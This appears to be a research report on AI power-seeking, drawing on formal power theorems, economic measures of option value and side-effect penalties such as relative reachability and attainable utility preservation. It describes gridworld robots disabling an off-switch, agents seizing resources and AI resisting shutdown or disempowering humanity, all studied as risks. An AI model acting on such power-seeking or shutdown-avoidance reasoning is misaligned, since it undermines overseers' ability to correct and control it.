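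A bias can also make one outcome more likely than another without making it likely. Someone asked to pick a number up to a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but will probably say neither. Gallow uses this example to point out that an AI could be more likely to exterminate humanity than to take up gardening without being likely to exterminate humanity.

Tarsney adds that no complete ranking of positions by power would predict what agents with unknown goals will choose. In a lottery with ten possible outcomes, suppose one position lets the agent remove any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. Another lets it make one outcome three times as likely as each of the others, with a probability of 3/12 against 1/12 for each of the rest. An agent that dislikes one outcome and is happy with any other prefers the first position, because it is then certain to be satisfied,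 compared with a chance of 11/12 in the second. An agent that wants only one outcome prefers the second position, which gives it a chance of 1/4 instead of 1/9, so neither position is simply more powerful.

This uncertainty shrinks if an agent could become almost all-powerful. Tarsney defines absolute power as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Both agents in the lottery would welcome absolute power, because it would let them remove the outcome they dislike or secure the one they want. An agent that maximises expected utility (the probability-weighted average of how much it values each outcome) could not be in a better position. Nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive, and an agent with little influence might take large risks to get it.

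The prediction that an AI will seek domination is therefore more plausible if the AI is far ahead of everyone else than if it has many rivals of similar strength. Tarsney points out that, among many rivals, even the most powerful cannot hope for anything like absolute power, and that pursuing power is dangerous and rules out some attractive lives, such as a quiet private one. An agent that could gain absolute power might still decline to try if its prospects are already very good or if the attempt would require very great sacrifices. Tarsney also leaves open whether real AI systems will have anything like random goals.

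### From an agent's options to other people's

Power in Tarsney's sense is not inherently scarce, so an agent can gain it without taking it from anyone. For example, four friends ordering a pizza might all like mushrooms and green peppers, but if any one of them asked for something else, the others would agree. Each of them then has absolute power over the pizza. Power becomes scarce when people want different things and won't give way, because each can then get what they want only if the others can't stop them.

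Stavrianos makes this more exact for games with several players. A player's power is the reward they could expect if they responded as well as possible to what the others are doing, averaged over the goals they might have. In a constant-sum game, the players' rewards always add up to the same total, so one player can gain only if another loses. Stavrianos proves that the players' powers add up to at least that total, and equal it only when every player is already responding as well as possible.

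In chess, for example, a win can be scored as 1 and a loss as −1, so that the rewards add up to zero. When two beginners play, each makes mistakes that a perfect player could exploit, so each has the power to win and their powers add up to 2. As they improve, they make fewer such mistakes, and between perfect players the powers add up to zero. Stavrianos suggests that power may become scarcer as agents get better at taking their opportunities, but suspects that players who all want the same thing can all have as much power as possible at once. A follow-up, *Game theoretic alignment in terms of attainable utility*, offers the hypothesis that scarcity depends more generally on how far the players' aims agree.

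An agent that disempowered people might also lose options of its own. Gallow suggests that a future without humans could contain comparatively few choices, because other thinking beings tend to force decisions on an agent. But people could also threaten the agent's survival, and with it all its later choices. Gallow's suggestion also depends on counting every forced decision as a gain in options. A prisoner under questioning has many decisions to make, but few people would say the prisoner has many options.

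### When keeping options open is the goal

Thorstad, Gallow and Tarsney mostly discuss agents that want options as a means to something else. The analysis below is this report's own, and applies their arguments to an agent whose final goal is to keep options open.

If designers give an agent the goal of gaining POWER for its own sake, predicting what it will do doesn't require a claim about most goals, or about what it would do if someone rearranged its values. Such an agent may also seek power in situations where most agents would not. In the small environment where going north leads to more POWER but is a detour for most goals, it goes north every time. This assumes that training succeeds in giving the agent this goal.

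The answer to Thorstad's question about how strongly an agent would pursue options depends on how the agent scores them. Suppose an agent can reach 100 destinations and stay in any of them. It could try to seize resources that would raise the number to 1,000, but if the attempt fails, people will shut it down, leaving it only one destination. An agent that maximised the expected number of destinations would make the attempt even with a 90% chance of failure. An agent that maximised POWER, with the uniform rewards used earlier, would do so only if the chance of failure were below about 1.8%, because success would raise its POWER only from 0.990 to 0.999, while failure would cut it to 0.5. Both agents would seize the resources if the attempt were safe enough and nothing else held them back, which fits Tarsney's point about agents with a good chance of near-absolute power.

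The roulette game shows another difference, between maximising the expected number of choices still to come in the game and maximising the chance of survival. An agent with the first goal keeps playing until it dies. At every stage, it can expect five more choices after the present one if it always plays, and none if it takes the safe option. An agent with the second goal takes the safe option at once. Gallow's distinction between favouring options and securing them therefore still holds, but whoever writes the goal decides which the agent does.

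Designers also have to decide whose options count. If the agent preserves its own options, people matter to it only as sources of those options or threats to them. If it preserves humanity's, disempowering people directly reduces the options it is trying to protect. But its own survival and resources are still useful for protecting those options, so it might resist shutdown for people's sake, unless the ability to switch it off is one of the human options it has to preserve.

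Dreamland is more troubling when the agent only counts reachable states. An agent with ordinary goals might lose interest in sheep that are so alike, but this one has no reason to care how alike they are. Even an agent that maximises POWER, with independent uniform rewards, would prefer Dreamland, since 95 sheep give it a POWER of 0.99 and the right-hand room gives it only 2/3. The agent might still acquire resources, too. If Dreamland ran on a computer, each extra bit of memory would double the number of possible states, so the agent would have a reason to gather hardware before it went in.

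An agent that went off to count sheep would do little harm, but one that counted humanity's options might move everyone into a sealed world, with no way out, where they could choose among a trillion wallpaper patterns. They might be able to reach more states than before, but they would have lost almost every future they cared about. Either reading can avoid this only if someone says which futures matter. The protective reading forbids the move if the futures outside are important, because entering would make them permanently impossible. The maximising reading could give less weight to differences that don't matter to people.

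## Can options be measured without favouring some values?

To rank a few important futures above a trillion wallpaper patterns, a measure of options must do more than count them. Economists have looked for such a measure since at least the 1970s. They treat a person's options as a menu from which the person will later choose one item, and they ask when one menu offers more choice than another. If one menu contains everything on the other plus something extra, hardly anyone would say it offers less choice. When each menu has something the other lacks, the answer depends on the measure used.

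### Counting

Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, proposed three rules for comparing menus:

1. All one-item menus offer the same freedom, because none of them offers a choice.
2. A menu of two items offers more freedom than either item alone.
3. Adding the same new item to two menus doesn't change how they compare.

Each rule looks harmless, but together they permit only a ranking by the number of items on the menu. A menu with only a train offers as much freedom as one with only a blue car, by the first rule. Adding a red car to both leaves them equal, by the third rule, and repeating such steps shows that any two menus of the same length are equal. The second rule says that a train and a bus together offer more freedom than the bus alone. Adding a bicycle to both shows that three items offer more than two, and further additions extend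 this to longer menus.

Pattanaik and Xu called this a "naive principle". According to *Freedom of choice and diversity of options* (van Hees, 2004), they saw their result as a sort of impossibility theorem, meaning that at least one of the rules must be dropped. Their own example counts against the third rule, which implies that someone who can travel by blue car or red car has as much freedom as someone who can travel by train or red car, although the first traveller can choose only the car's colour.

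The economist Amartya Sen also objected to the first rule. Someone who may only walk home and someone who may only hop home on one leg have one option each, but Sen thought it absurd to call them equally free, given what people prefer. Van Hees answers that preferences affect how valuable a person's freedom is but aren't needed to measure how much freedom there is. That distinction gives little help to an agent whose goal is to increase options, because it will value whatever its measure counts.

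Counting options can still be a reasonable guide when we know nothing about what people want. *Power and Freedom in Mechanisms* (2025), which studies rules that turn several people's choices into an outcome, adapts the count into an index of freedom and relates it to how highly a person with random preferences would rank the outcome. But real preferences aren't random, and few people would care as much about the colour of the car as about whether there is a train.

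### Who decides what differs?

The obvious fix is to count an item for less if it resembles something already on the menu. Pattanaik and Xu tried this in 2000 by grouping similar items and counting the groups. The two cars then count as one option. But a blue train and a red bus count as much as a blue train and a glass of red wine, because the method has no degrees of similarity.

Using degrees of similarity leads to a different problem. Suppose the items are holidays in Greece lasting one, two, three or four weeks, and a new item adds more freedom the further it is from the nearest item already on the menu. By the first rule, a menu with only the one-week holiday offers as much freedom as a menu with only the four-week holiday. Three weeks is further from one week than from four, so adding a three-week holiday to both menus ranks {1, 3} above {3, 4}. A two-week holiday is one week from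 the nearest item on either menu, so adding it to both keeps the order the same and ranks {1, 2, 3} above {2, 3, 4}. But adding the two-week holiday first and the three-week holiday second ranks {2, 3, 4} above {1, 2, 3}. Van Hees proves that measuring the distance to the furthest item instead of the nearest also leads to a contradiction.

In *A Theory of Diversity*, Nehring and Puppe (2002) avoid the contradiction by starting from attributes. Each attribute has a weight, and a set's value is the total weight of the attributes found in at least one of its members. An attribute counts once however many members share it, so a near-copy adds little.

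For example, suppose a conservation body is already saving whales and can afford to save either rhinoceroses or sharks as well. It gives each species a weight of 3 for features that no other species has, and gives a weight of 2 to being a mammal and 2 to being a fish. Sharks would add 5, but rhinoceroses would add only 3 because whales are already mammals. If the body instead gives those weights of 2 to living in the sea and living on land, rhinoceroses add 5 and sharks add 3. Both versions are accurate about the animals but differ in which features the body values.

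The same method could deal with Thorstad's Dreamland. If counting a sheep has some weight and the identity of the sheep has almost none, 95 sheep are worth little more than one. But somebody has to decide that sheep are interchangeable and religions are not. The number of possible attributes grows quickly with the number of items, because any group of items might share something that matters. Ten futures allow for 1,023 such groups. In a later survey chapter, *Diversity*, Nehring and Puppe cite an argument that measuring diversity presupposes some form of value judgement. *On compromising freedom of choice and subjective* (2025) makes that judgement an explicit part of the measure, proposing that freedom depends jointly on how diverse the options are and how people value them.

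### Menus for people who don't know what they will want

Uncertainty about future tastes gives a more direct reason to want a long menu. In *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, Kreps (1979) considered someone who chooses a menu today and an item from it later. The theorem requires the person's ranking of menus to meet two conditions. The person must rank a menu at least as high as any shorter menu made from its items. And if adding certain items to a menu makes no difference to its rank, adding them to a longer menu that includes everything on the first must make no difference either.

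Kreps proved that anyone whose ranking meets these conditions ranks menus as if they had listed their possible future tastes and given each one a weight. The worth of a menu M is then

W(M) = Σ w(t) × (the value of the best item in M under taste t)

where the sum runs over all the tastes t, and w(t) is the weight of each. In Kreps's setting, one can read the weights as the person's own probabilities of ending up with each taste.

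Suppose a town holds some land in trust for its grandchildren, who might turn out to want quiet or growth. The land could become a nature reserve, a village or a city. The quiet taste values these at 10, 6 and 0, and the growth taste values them at 0, 6 and 10. The town can't keep every possibility open, so it has to compare menus:

| Menu left to the grandchildren | Best under quiet | Best under growth | Worth if quiet has weight 3/4 | Worth if growth has weight 3/4 |
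|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reserve or village | 10 | 6 | 9 | 7 |
| Village or city | 6 | 10 | 7 | 9 |
| Reserve only | 10 | 0 | 7.5 | 2.5 |

The first two menus have the same number of items, and changing the weights reverses their ranking. With a weight of 3/4 on quiet, even the reserve alone ranks above the choice between a village and a city, so a menu with one option can be worth more than a menu with two.

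Equal weights are not neutral, because their effect depends on how each taste is scaled and how the tastes are divided up. They make the first two menus worth 8 each only because both tastes use a scale that goes up to 10. If the growth taste ran from 0 to 20 instead, equal weights would give 11 for the first menu and 13 for the second. Keeping the original scale and giving growth a weight of 2/3 would produce the same ranking. We therefore can't tell from a ranking of menus whether someone thinks growth is more likely or only thinks more is at stake if it comes. Sadowski (2009), in *Conditional Preference for Flexibility*, makes this point about models of Kreps's type, in which tastes and beliefs can't be told apart. Dividing up the tastes differently also changes the result. If growth were split into a taste for tall cities and a taste for sprawling ones, it would get two-thirds of the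 total weight.

Economists can infer more if they observe more of a person's choices. In *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini enrich the set of things the person chooses between, which gives uniqueness results that Kreps's model doesn't allow. Ahn and Sarver also use the choices people later make from their menus. If people correctly anticipate those choices, the two kinds of evidence together identify both the probabilities and how much is at stake under each taste. Neither method helps much when somebody is preserving humanity's options now, because the later choices will be made by people who may not exist yet. Ahn and Sarver also analyse people who completely overlook a taste they turn out to have. A planner who overlooked the quiet taste would see no loss in giving up the reserve.

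### The same formula in other measures

Kreps's formula covers both of the earlier measures. It gives the count if there is one taste for each item, which values that item at 1 and everything else at 0, and all these tastes have the same weight. So counting also uses weights, which are easy to miss because they are all equal. The formula gives Nehring and Puppe's measure if there is instead one taste for each attribute, which anything with that attribute satisfies. Nehring (1999) gave a simple proof of Kreps's theorem using a mathematical tool that also appears in the theory of diversity.

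POWER has the same form, but it uses goals instead of tastes and the probabilities of those goals instead of weights. Turner and colleagues write that "POWER is sensitive to choice of distribution", and that one distribution gives the most POWER even to the terminal state.

Shutdown can have more POWER than the right-hand room, where the agent can settle in either of two places, even if the distribution of goals isn't extreme. Suppose a fraction q of goals give a reward of 1 for shutdown and 0 for everything else, while the remaining goals have independent uniform rewards as before. Shutdown then has a POWER of 1/2 + q/2, and the right-hand room has 2/3 × (1 − q), so shutdown is ahead when q is above 1/7.

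Turner and colleagues avoid this problem by counting relabelled distributions, provided that one state's options contain a copy of the other's. But a copy need not contain the same futures. If the left-hand room were a library and the right-hand room a pair of broom cupboards, the right-hand room would still contain a copy of the left-hand one. The method treats places as interchangeable, much as Pattanaik and Xu's first rule treats all one-item menus as equal. It also compares states only in pairs. Shutdown may rank below the left-hand room under most distributions, and the left-hand room may rank below the right-hand one under most distributions, but these need not be the same distributions. The result therefore doesn't show that the whole ranking holds under most distributions.

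Some recent proposals for AI systems try to avoid guessing what people want. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), the robot forms no beliefs about people's actual goals and aggregates their ability to achieve many possible ones. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) suggests using a set of possible goals that covers every course the future could take, with each course fulfilling exactly one goal. This protects against leaving a goal out, but the designers still have to decide how to divide the possible futures into goals. A list with a thousand kinds of city and one kind of nature reserve could give cities far more influence on the total.

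### Two sources of partiality

All the measures that fit Kreps's formula favour acquisition in one respect. As long as no weight is negative, adding an item to a menu never lowers the menu's worth, because the best item under each taste either stays the same or improves. If the town can acquire the next field without giving anything up, its grandchildren can do everything they could have done before, and perhaps more, so none of these measures will rate their options lower.

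Measures do differ in how strongly they favour acquisition. The count adds the same amount for every new item. Nehring and Puppe's measure adds less for a new item the more its attributes are already present, and Kreps's formula adds nothing for an item that isn't the best under any taste. For instance, if the grandchildren can already have either a reserve or a city, the option of a village is worth nothing extra under Kreps's formula.

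Some measures of diversity don't favour additions. Nehring and Puppe distinguish the richness of a collection, which additions never reduce, from its heterogeneity, which falls if one type crowds out the rest. A common index of heterogeneity is 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares. If reserves and cities each cover half of a region, the index is 2, or two effective types. If the cities expand to cover nine-tenths of the region, it falls to about 1.2. An agent that maximised this index would have a reason to stop the expansion. But the index measures what exists, which may differ from what people could still choose, and other indices in the same family can rank the same collections differently. Shares of 60%, 30% and 10% are more heterogeneous than two equal halves on this index (2.17 against 2), but less so on one that uses only the largest share (1.67 against 2). Nehring and Puppe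 find no guidance in the literature on how to choose between such indices.

The weights are a second source of partiality, and they matter whenever neither menu contains the other. This is the case with most large acquisitions, because they use something up. Suppose the town could leave its grandchildren the reserve and the village, or mine the reserve and use the money to make ten kinds of city possible, each worth 10 to the growth taste and nothing to the quiet one. Mining raises the number of options from 2 to 11. With a weight of 3/4 on growth, mining raises the worth of the menu from 7 to 9. With a weight of 3/4 on quiet, mining lowers it from 9 to 7. The choice of weights therefore determines whether mining counts as expanding or reducing the grandchildren's options, and the result can go against acquisition as easily as for it.

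The town could set no weights and call one menu better than another only if it is at least as good under every taste and better under at least one. This rule would never count against buying the field, so it keeps the first kind of partiality. It would not rank the mine as better or worse, because the mine improves the menu under one taste and worsens it under the other. The rule also depends on who lists the tastes. If they left out the taste for quiet, the rule would favour the mine.

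## Is avoiding irreversible loss different from maximising what can be reached?

Measures that fit Kreps's formula tend to favour acquiring the next field, whereas the protective reading seems to give no reason to want it. How far the two readings really differ depends on how one states the protective rule and on what would happen if nobody did anything.

### A door and a key

A household robot stands in a hall and can walk freely between the hall and three other rooms. Another door leads to a cellar and locks behind anyone who goes through it. A key to five more rooms lies on the hall table, and a visitor is about to pocket it.

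The house has ten places. If the robot does nothing, it can reach five of them (the four open ones and the cellar). If it takes the key, it can reach all ten. If it enters the cellar, it cannot leave. Both readings imply that the robot should stay out of the cellar, but only the maximising reading clearly implies that it should take the key.

The visitor matters because, if the key were going to stay on the table for ever, the five extra rooms would count as reachable even before the robot picked it up. In a world without chance events or other people, an agent can never add to the set of things it could eventually reach, because whatever a move leads to was already reachable by making that move. The most it can do is avoid shrinking the set, so the two readings lead to the same choices. They can lead to different choices when opportunities expire, or when a measure gives near futures more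 weight than distant ones, as POWER does for impatient agents. Most real opportunities do expire, so the readings usually differ in practice.

### Penalising losses

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, turned the protective reading into a formula. They wanted to stop robots from doing needless damage on the way to a goal, such as breaking a vase that stands on the shortest path. A ban on all irreversible changes would be too strict, because nobody can make an omelette without breaking eggs. They therefore subtract a penalty from the robot's reward at every step:

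total reward = task reward − β × d(present state; baseline state)

The baseline is a state chosen for comparison, d measures how far the present state falls short of it, and β sets how much that shortfall counts. With a suitable β, the penalty is larger than the benefit of saving a few seconds by walking through the vase, but smaller than the reward for making the omelette.

To define d, they first define the reachability of a state y from a state x:

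R(x; y) = the highest expected value of γᵣᴺ that any policy can achieve

Here N is the number of steps the robot takes to get from x to y, and γᵣ is a discount rate. If γᵣ is 1, R is the robot's best chance of ever getting to y.

One could simply penalise the robot for being unable to return to the baseline. But that penalty reaches its maximum after a single irreversible act, so a robot that has broken one vase loses nothing more by breaking a hundred. Relative reachability avoids this by looking at every state s in the set S of all possible states:

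d = (1/|S|) × Σ max(R(baseline; s) − R(present; s), 0)

The sum adds up every loss of reachability, counts gains as zero, and divides by the number of states.

Krakovna and colleagues tested both penalties in a small grid where a box blocks the way to a goal. The robot can push the box down into a corner, where it gets stuck, or take a slightly longer route and push it to the right. The robot can't restore the exact starting position after either push, because even if it pushes the box back from the right, the robot ends up on the wrong side of the box. The simple penalty was therefore the same for both routes, and the robot took the shorter one. With relative reachability, it took the longer one, because a box in the corner puts many more states out of reach.

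They also give a more general formula, in which a function f converts each change in value, v, into a penalty. v is positive for a loss compared with the baseline and negative for a gain. Relative reachability uses f(v) = max(v, 0). The alternative f(v) = |v| penalises gains as heavily as losses. One can also choose f(v) = v, which lets gains cancel losses, so an agent that minimises this penalty maximises what it can reach.

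The table applies all three to the house. For simplicity, it counts only the places where the robot can stand, and it uses doing nothing as the baseline.

| Action | Places within reach | Losses only | Losses and gains | Gains cancel losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Take the key | 10 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Enter the cellar | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

A penalty of −0.5 is a reward, so the maximiser takes the key. A rule that penalises only losses permits acquisition but doesn't encourage it. A robot under this rule has no reason to take the key for its own sake, but it would take the key if one of the five rooms contained anything useful for its task.

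The maximiser also accepts any loss that a larger gain makes up for. Krakovna and colleagues raise a similar problem for empowerment, an information-theoretic measure of how much an agent's actions can influence later states. If a robot replaces a plate of sushi with a vase, its empowerment may stay the same even though the sushi is gone. Relative reachability counts the loss because it compares the two situations state by state.

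### Penalising gains as well

In *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, published two years before the theorems on power, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) gave a reason to penalise a robot for becoming more able as well as less able. They imagine a factory robot with a badly specified reward. Its designers can correct the reward after they notice a mistake, but only if the robot hasn't already wrecked the equipment and lets them make the correction. If the robot expected to be switched off and lost points only for reducing its abilities, it could hide somewhere in the factory without penalty, because it would be able to do more than if it had done nothing and been switched off.

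The attainable utility preservation method gives the robot a list of auxiliary goals besides its task. Q_i(s, a) is the discounted reward the robot could collect for goal i if it took action a in state s and then pursued that goal as well as it could. ∅ stands for doing nothing.

PENALTY(s, a) = Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|

SCALE(s) = Σ Q_i(s, ∅)

adjusted reward = R(s, a) − λ × PENALTY(s, a)/SCALE(s)

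Suppose the robot could score 4, 6 and 10 on three auxiliary goals after doing nothing. Breaking a machine would change these scores to 2, 6 and 8. Taking over a second machine would change them to 6, 6 and 12. The penalty is 4 in both cases and the scale is 20, so with λ at 0.67, each action subtracts about 0.13 from the robot's reward. The robot will take over the second machine only if doing so improves its task reward by more than that.

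The auxiliary goals don't have to include the designers' actual goal. In the experiments, each auxiliary goal assigned random numbers to states, and as few as five goals were enough to produce cautious behaviour. Turner and colleagues explain that goals overlap, so damaging expensive equipment in a factory interferes with almost anything one might want to do there.

They tested the method in five small grids. In the first two, the robot could reach its goal without wedging a crate in a corner or bumping into a person. In the third, it would shut down before reaching the goal unless it disabled an off-switch, so the best outcome was for it to leave the switch alone and fail the task. In the fourth, it earned a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt and was not supposed to put the vase back on the belt afterwards. In the fifth, it was supposed to let a moving pallet reach the person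 waiting for it.

| Robot | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Relative reachability | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Attainable utility, losses only | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Attainable utility, losses and gains | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |

The last two robots differ only in whether gains are penalised, and only the robot penalised for gains left the off-switch alone. Krakovna and colleagues found the same pattern when they used inaction as the baseline. For both measures, the versions that penalised only losses disabled the switch, while those that penalised both gains and losses did not. Whether gains are penalised seems to matter more here than which measure is used.

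Even the full penalty can fail if the robot looks only one step ahead. A simpler version of attainable utility preservation disabled the switch. If it had done nothing for one step, it could still have disabled the switch on the next, so disabling it at once seemed to gain only one step of activity. With the discount rate of 0.996 used in the experiments, the penalty on a goal that rewards staying on was 1, instead of the 250 that a comparison with actual shutdown would give. The key that lies on the table for ever raises the same difficulty, since an opportunity the robot could take later already counts as within reach. The successful version compared doing nothing throughout with acting once and then doing nothing for several steps.

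These tests show that the penalties can work under favourable conditions. The planning robots had perfect models of tiny worlds, and Krakovna and colleagues chose each β by trying eight values and keeping the one that scored best on the designers' true preferences, which the robot couldn't see. The designers of a real robot would have no such score. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on attainable utility preservation and adjusts λ while the agent operates, to guarantee a limit on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes.

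Krakovna and colleagues warn that penalising gains can hinder desirable change more than penalising losses does. In the house, the penalty is 0.5 for taking the key and only 0.4 for entering the cellar, so the robot would choose to lock itself away from four rooms rather than gain access to five. A rule like this discourages acquisition by favouring the state that inaction would produce, which goes further than protecting important futures.

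Both methods also measure what the robot can bring about, which is only a proxy for what people can bring about. Suppose the robot locks the family in a bedroom and keeps the key. Because it can let them out at any time, it can still reach every state it could before, so relative reachability with γᵣ at 1 gives no penalty. But the family can't undo the change, and they have lost nearly all their options until the robot lets them out.

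### Preserved compared with what?

A maximiser needs no baseline, because when gains cancel losses, changing the baseline adds the same amount to the penalty for every available action and leaves their order unchanged. Under the protective reading, changing the baseline can reverse the advice. At the start, before the visitor reaches the table, all ten places are within the robot's reach. If that is the baseline, doing nothing has a penalty of 0.5 and taking the key has none, so taking the key now counts as preservation, although nothing in the house has changed.

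Krakovna and colleagues used the example of a sushi restaurant to show what can go wrong with this baseline. A conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer, and a robot can reach its goal equally fast whether or not it disturbs the dish. With the starting state as the baseline, robots using either relative reachability or attainable utility took the dish off the belt, because the customer eating it would be an irreversible change. The robots let the customer eat when the baseline was instead what would have happened if the robot had done nothing.

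People often choose to give up some options in order to use others, as when they eat a meal, marry or build on a plot of land. An AI that protected every future that is possible today would have to stop people from making such choices, and it would count this as keeping their options open.

Comparing the present with what would have happened if the robot had never acted creates a different problem. A vase on a conveyor belt will break unless the robot rescues it, and the robot gets a reward for the rescue. But once the vase is safe, the world differs from the one in which the robot did nothing, so the robot keeps getting penalised. Robots penalised this way often collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt to break.

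Both research groups therefore preferred to compare each action with what would happen if the robot did nothing from that point on. This removes the incentive to undo a rescue, but it relies on inaction being harmless. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, a robot is driving along a winding road. If it did nothing, the car would crash and the coffee inside would spill anyway, so the robot is not penalised for spilling it.

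Whether humanity keeps its options often depends on what other people are doing. Suppose several companies are clearing the last forests on an island, and an AI has the task of preserving the islanders' options. If the baseline is the island as it stands, the AI has to stop the companies, and may need a great deal of power to do so. If the baseline is what would happen without the AI, it can let the companies clear the forests. It could even clear them itself without penalty, if the companies would have left the island in the same condition.

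The first baseline can also set off a race. If two robots in the hall are each told to preserve everything they could reach at the start, and only one can have the key, each has to get there first, even though neither is trying to increase what it can reach. Claims on unowned land or resources in space could start the same kind of race. The formulas also don't account for who has a right to the key, which may belong to the visitor. Somebody has to make that judgement separately to decide which losses an agent should prevent.

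### What waiting is worth

Economists have a separate argument for the protective reading. In 1974, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, argued that ordinary cost-benefit analysis undervalues waiting when a decision is irreversible and people will learn more later. The extra value of waiting is called quasi-option value. *What's the Option?* (Traeger 2013) explains it with a two-period model. In the first period, a decision-maker either develops a site, which is irreversible, or preserves it for now. Before the second period, they learn what the site is worth in its natural state.

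Suppose a town owns a wild valley. Developing it now would yield 16. Preserving it forever is equally likely to turn out to be worth 30 or 0. Developing it later, after the town has learned which value is correct, would yield 14, because the town loses some income by waiting.

| Plan | If the wild valley is worth 30 | If it is worth 0 | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Develop now | 16 | 16 | 16 |
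| Preserve for ever | 30 | 0 | 15 |
| Wait, learn, then choose | 30 | 14 | 22 |

A council that thinks it has to choose now or never will develop the valley, because 16 is more than 15. But if the council can wait, it should, because it can then keep the valley if it turns out to be valuable and develop it otherwise.

Postponing development is worth 22 with the prospect of learning and 15 without it, so the quasi-option value, in Traeger's terms, is 7. A related measure from the economics of investment, developed by Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck, is 6. It is the difference between the 22 and the 16 that the council could get at best if it had to decide now or never. The OECD's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment* calls this second figure the quasi-option value, so the term's meaning depends on the source.

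The case for waiting can hold even if delay greatly reduces what development yields. Waiting is worth 15 plus half of whatever later development yields, so it beats immediate development, which is worth 16, as long as the later yield is above 2. The case depends more on whether the council learns what the valley is worth. If it reached the second period knowing no more than before, it would choose between 15 for preservation and 14 for development, and it would have done better to develop immediately. If its chance of learning the valley's worth is q, waiting is worth 15 + 7q, which exceeds 16 only when q is above one in seven. Someone who asks humanity to postpone a large decision on these grounds therefore needs some reason to expect that people will use the time to learn more.

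Real decisions can also be partial, as when a town develops only part of a valley. *Information and the concept of option value* finds that some of the standard conclusions must be modified in such cases.

Few estimates of quasi-option value exist. The OECD chapter describes research on Costa Rican forests, which found that uncertainty about the forests' worth justified more conservation. But this effect mattered considerably less than ordinary valuation questions, such as how to count the forests' benefits to the rest of the world.

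Quasi-option value doesn't always favour nature or inaction. In a survey about improving the water of a lake in Iowa, 158 people valued the chance to learn more before committing to the improvement. The cost they attached to committing early came to more than 75% of what they were willing to pay on average. The irreversible step was spending the money. The OECD also points out that postponing action on climate change avoids unrecoverable costs but lets irreversible warming continue. When both acting and waiting close off options, the argument gives no general reason to prefer either.

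### When preserving means buying

Now suppose the town doesn't own the valley, and a mining company will destroy it unless the town buys it for 3. As before, the wild valley is worth 30 or 0 with equal chance. Buying it has an expected value of 15 − 3 = 12, while doing nothing gets the town 0.

If the town may also develop the valley later for 14, the purchase is worth 22 − 3 = 19. The extra 7 is the same quasi-option value that justified leaving the first council's valley alone. The same reasoning about uncertainty and irreversibility now supports acquisition, because inaction is the irreversible choice here.

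Buying a hundred such valleys on the same terms would have an expected net value of 1,200. The calculation doesn't set a number of valleys that would be enough. The town stops buying when it runs out of money, when prices rise too far, or when another valley would add less than the ones it already has. A cautious buyer that might later regret losing many things could therefore end up owning nearly as much as a buyer that wanted to own things.

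The calculation also includes only the town's benefits. If a neighbouring town would have bought the valley and looked after it equally well, the purchase only changes who decides. If the company would have used it to supply a hospital, the purchase takes an option away from the patients. The buyer can therefore gain 12 whether humanity's options grow, shrink or stay the same.

### Rules for AI models

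Two AI companies' published rules combine caution about damage with limits on an AI's control over people. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, treats controlling side effects as a way to limit errors. In a later explanation of its approach, OpenAI writes that models acting as agents should fill in missing details themselves "while carefully controlling real-world side effects".

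OpenAI revised these rules in October 2026. Its *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes the new version as organised around five values, including harm minimisation and faithfulness to human intent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found that controlling side effects had moved from a root-level principle to a user-level one, which users can explicitly override. Under a separate root-level rule, models must treat side effects as real unless explicitly instructed otherwise, even when a task looks like a simulation or a test. Models must also actively support oversight, correction and attempts to shut them down.

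The opening of Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) states the protective reading almost directly, as an aim for humanity. Humanity needn't get everything right in the transition to powerful AI, Anthropic writes, "but we do need to avoid irrecoverable mistakes". The first property it lists wanting in its models is that they not undermine appropriate human mechanisms for overseeing AI. Semafor's *Anthropic vows to protect humanity with AI ‘constitution’* (2026) reports that the document also forbids Claude to "kill or disempower" humanity.

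Rules against irreversible damage and rules requiring respect for oversight each cover cases that the other misses. A robot that only avoids irreversible damage could lock the family in the bedroom, as long as it kept the key, and one that only respects oversight could break a vase that nobody had told it to protect. A rule that the robot may take only what its task requires would cover smaller acquisitions, such as the five spare rooms. Unlike attainable utility preservation, this rule would not penalise the robot for picking up the key if its task was to fetch something from one of those rooms.

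These rules also resolve part of the baseline problem by leaving it to people. OpenAI says that models should not autonomously pursue the goal of benefiting humanity. The new Spec, as Mowshowitz quotes it, warns that a model that privately decides "what future society should choose" undermines human agency. A robot that followed this advice and saw the visitor reach for the key would tell the family and let them decide whether to object.

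## What happens when machines are given people's options as their objective?

Rules about side effects and oversight restrain a machine while it does some other task. A few researchers have instead designed machines whose task is to expand a person's options. These machines don't first work out what the person wants.

### Control in bits

Much of this work uses a measure called empowerment. *Empowerment* (2013), an introduction to the measure, describes it as how much an agent can "reliably and perceptibly influence the world". Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed it in *Empowerment* (2005) as a quantity that almost any creature would do well to increase. Their examples tied it to resources and rank. Sugar lets a bacterium live longer and reach more places, high rank gives a chimpanzee a wider choice of mates, and money gives a person more options.

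The definition comes from the theory of communication. It treats the agent's actions as a message sent into the world, and what the agent senses some steps later as the message received. Empowerment is the capacity of that channel:

empowerment = the maximum, over all ways of choosing actions, of I(A; S)

A is a sequence of actions and S is what the agent senses afterwards. I(A; S) is their mutual information, the average number of bits learned about A by observing S.

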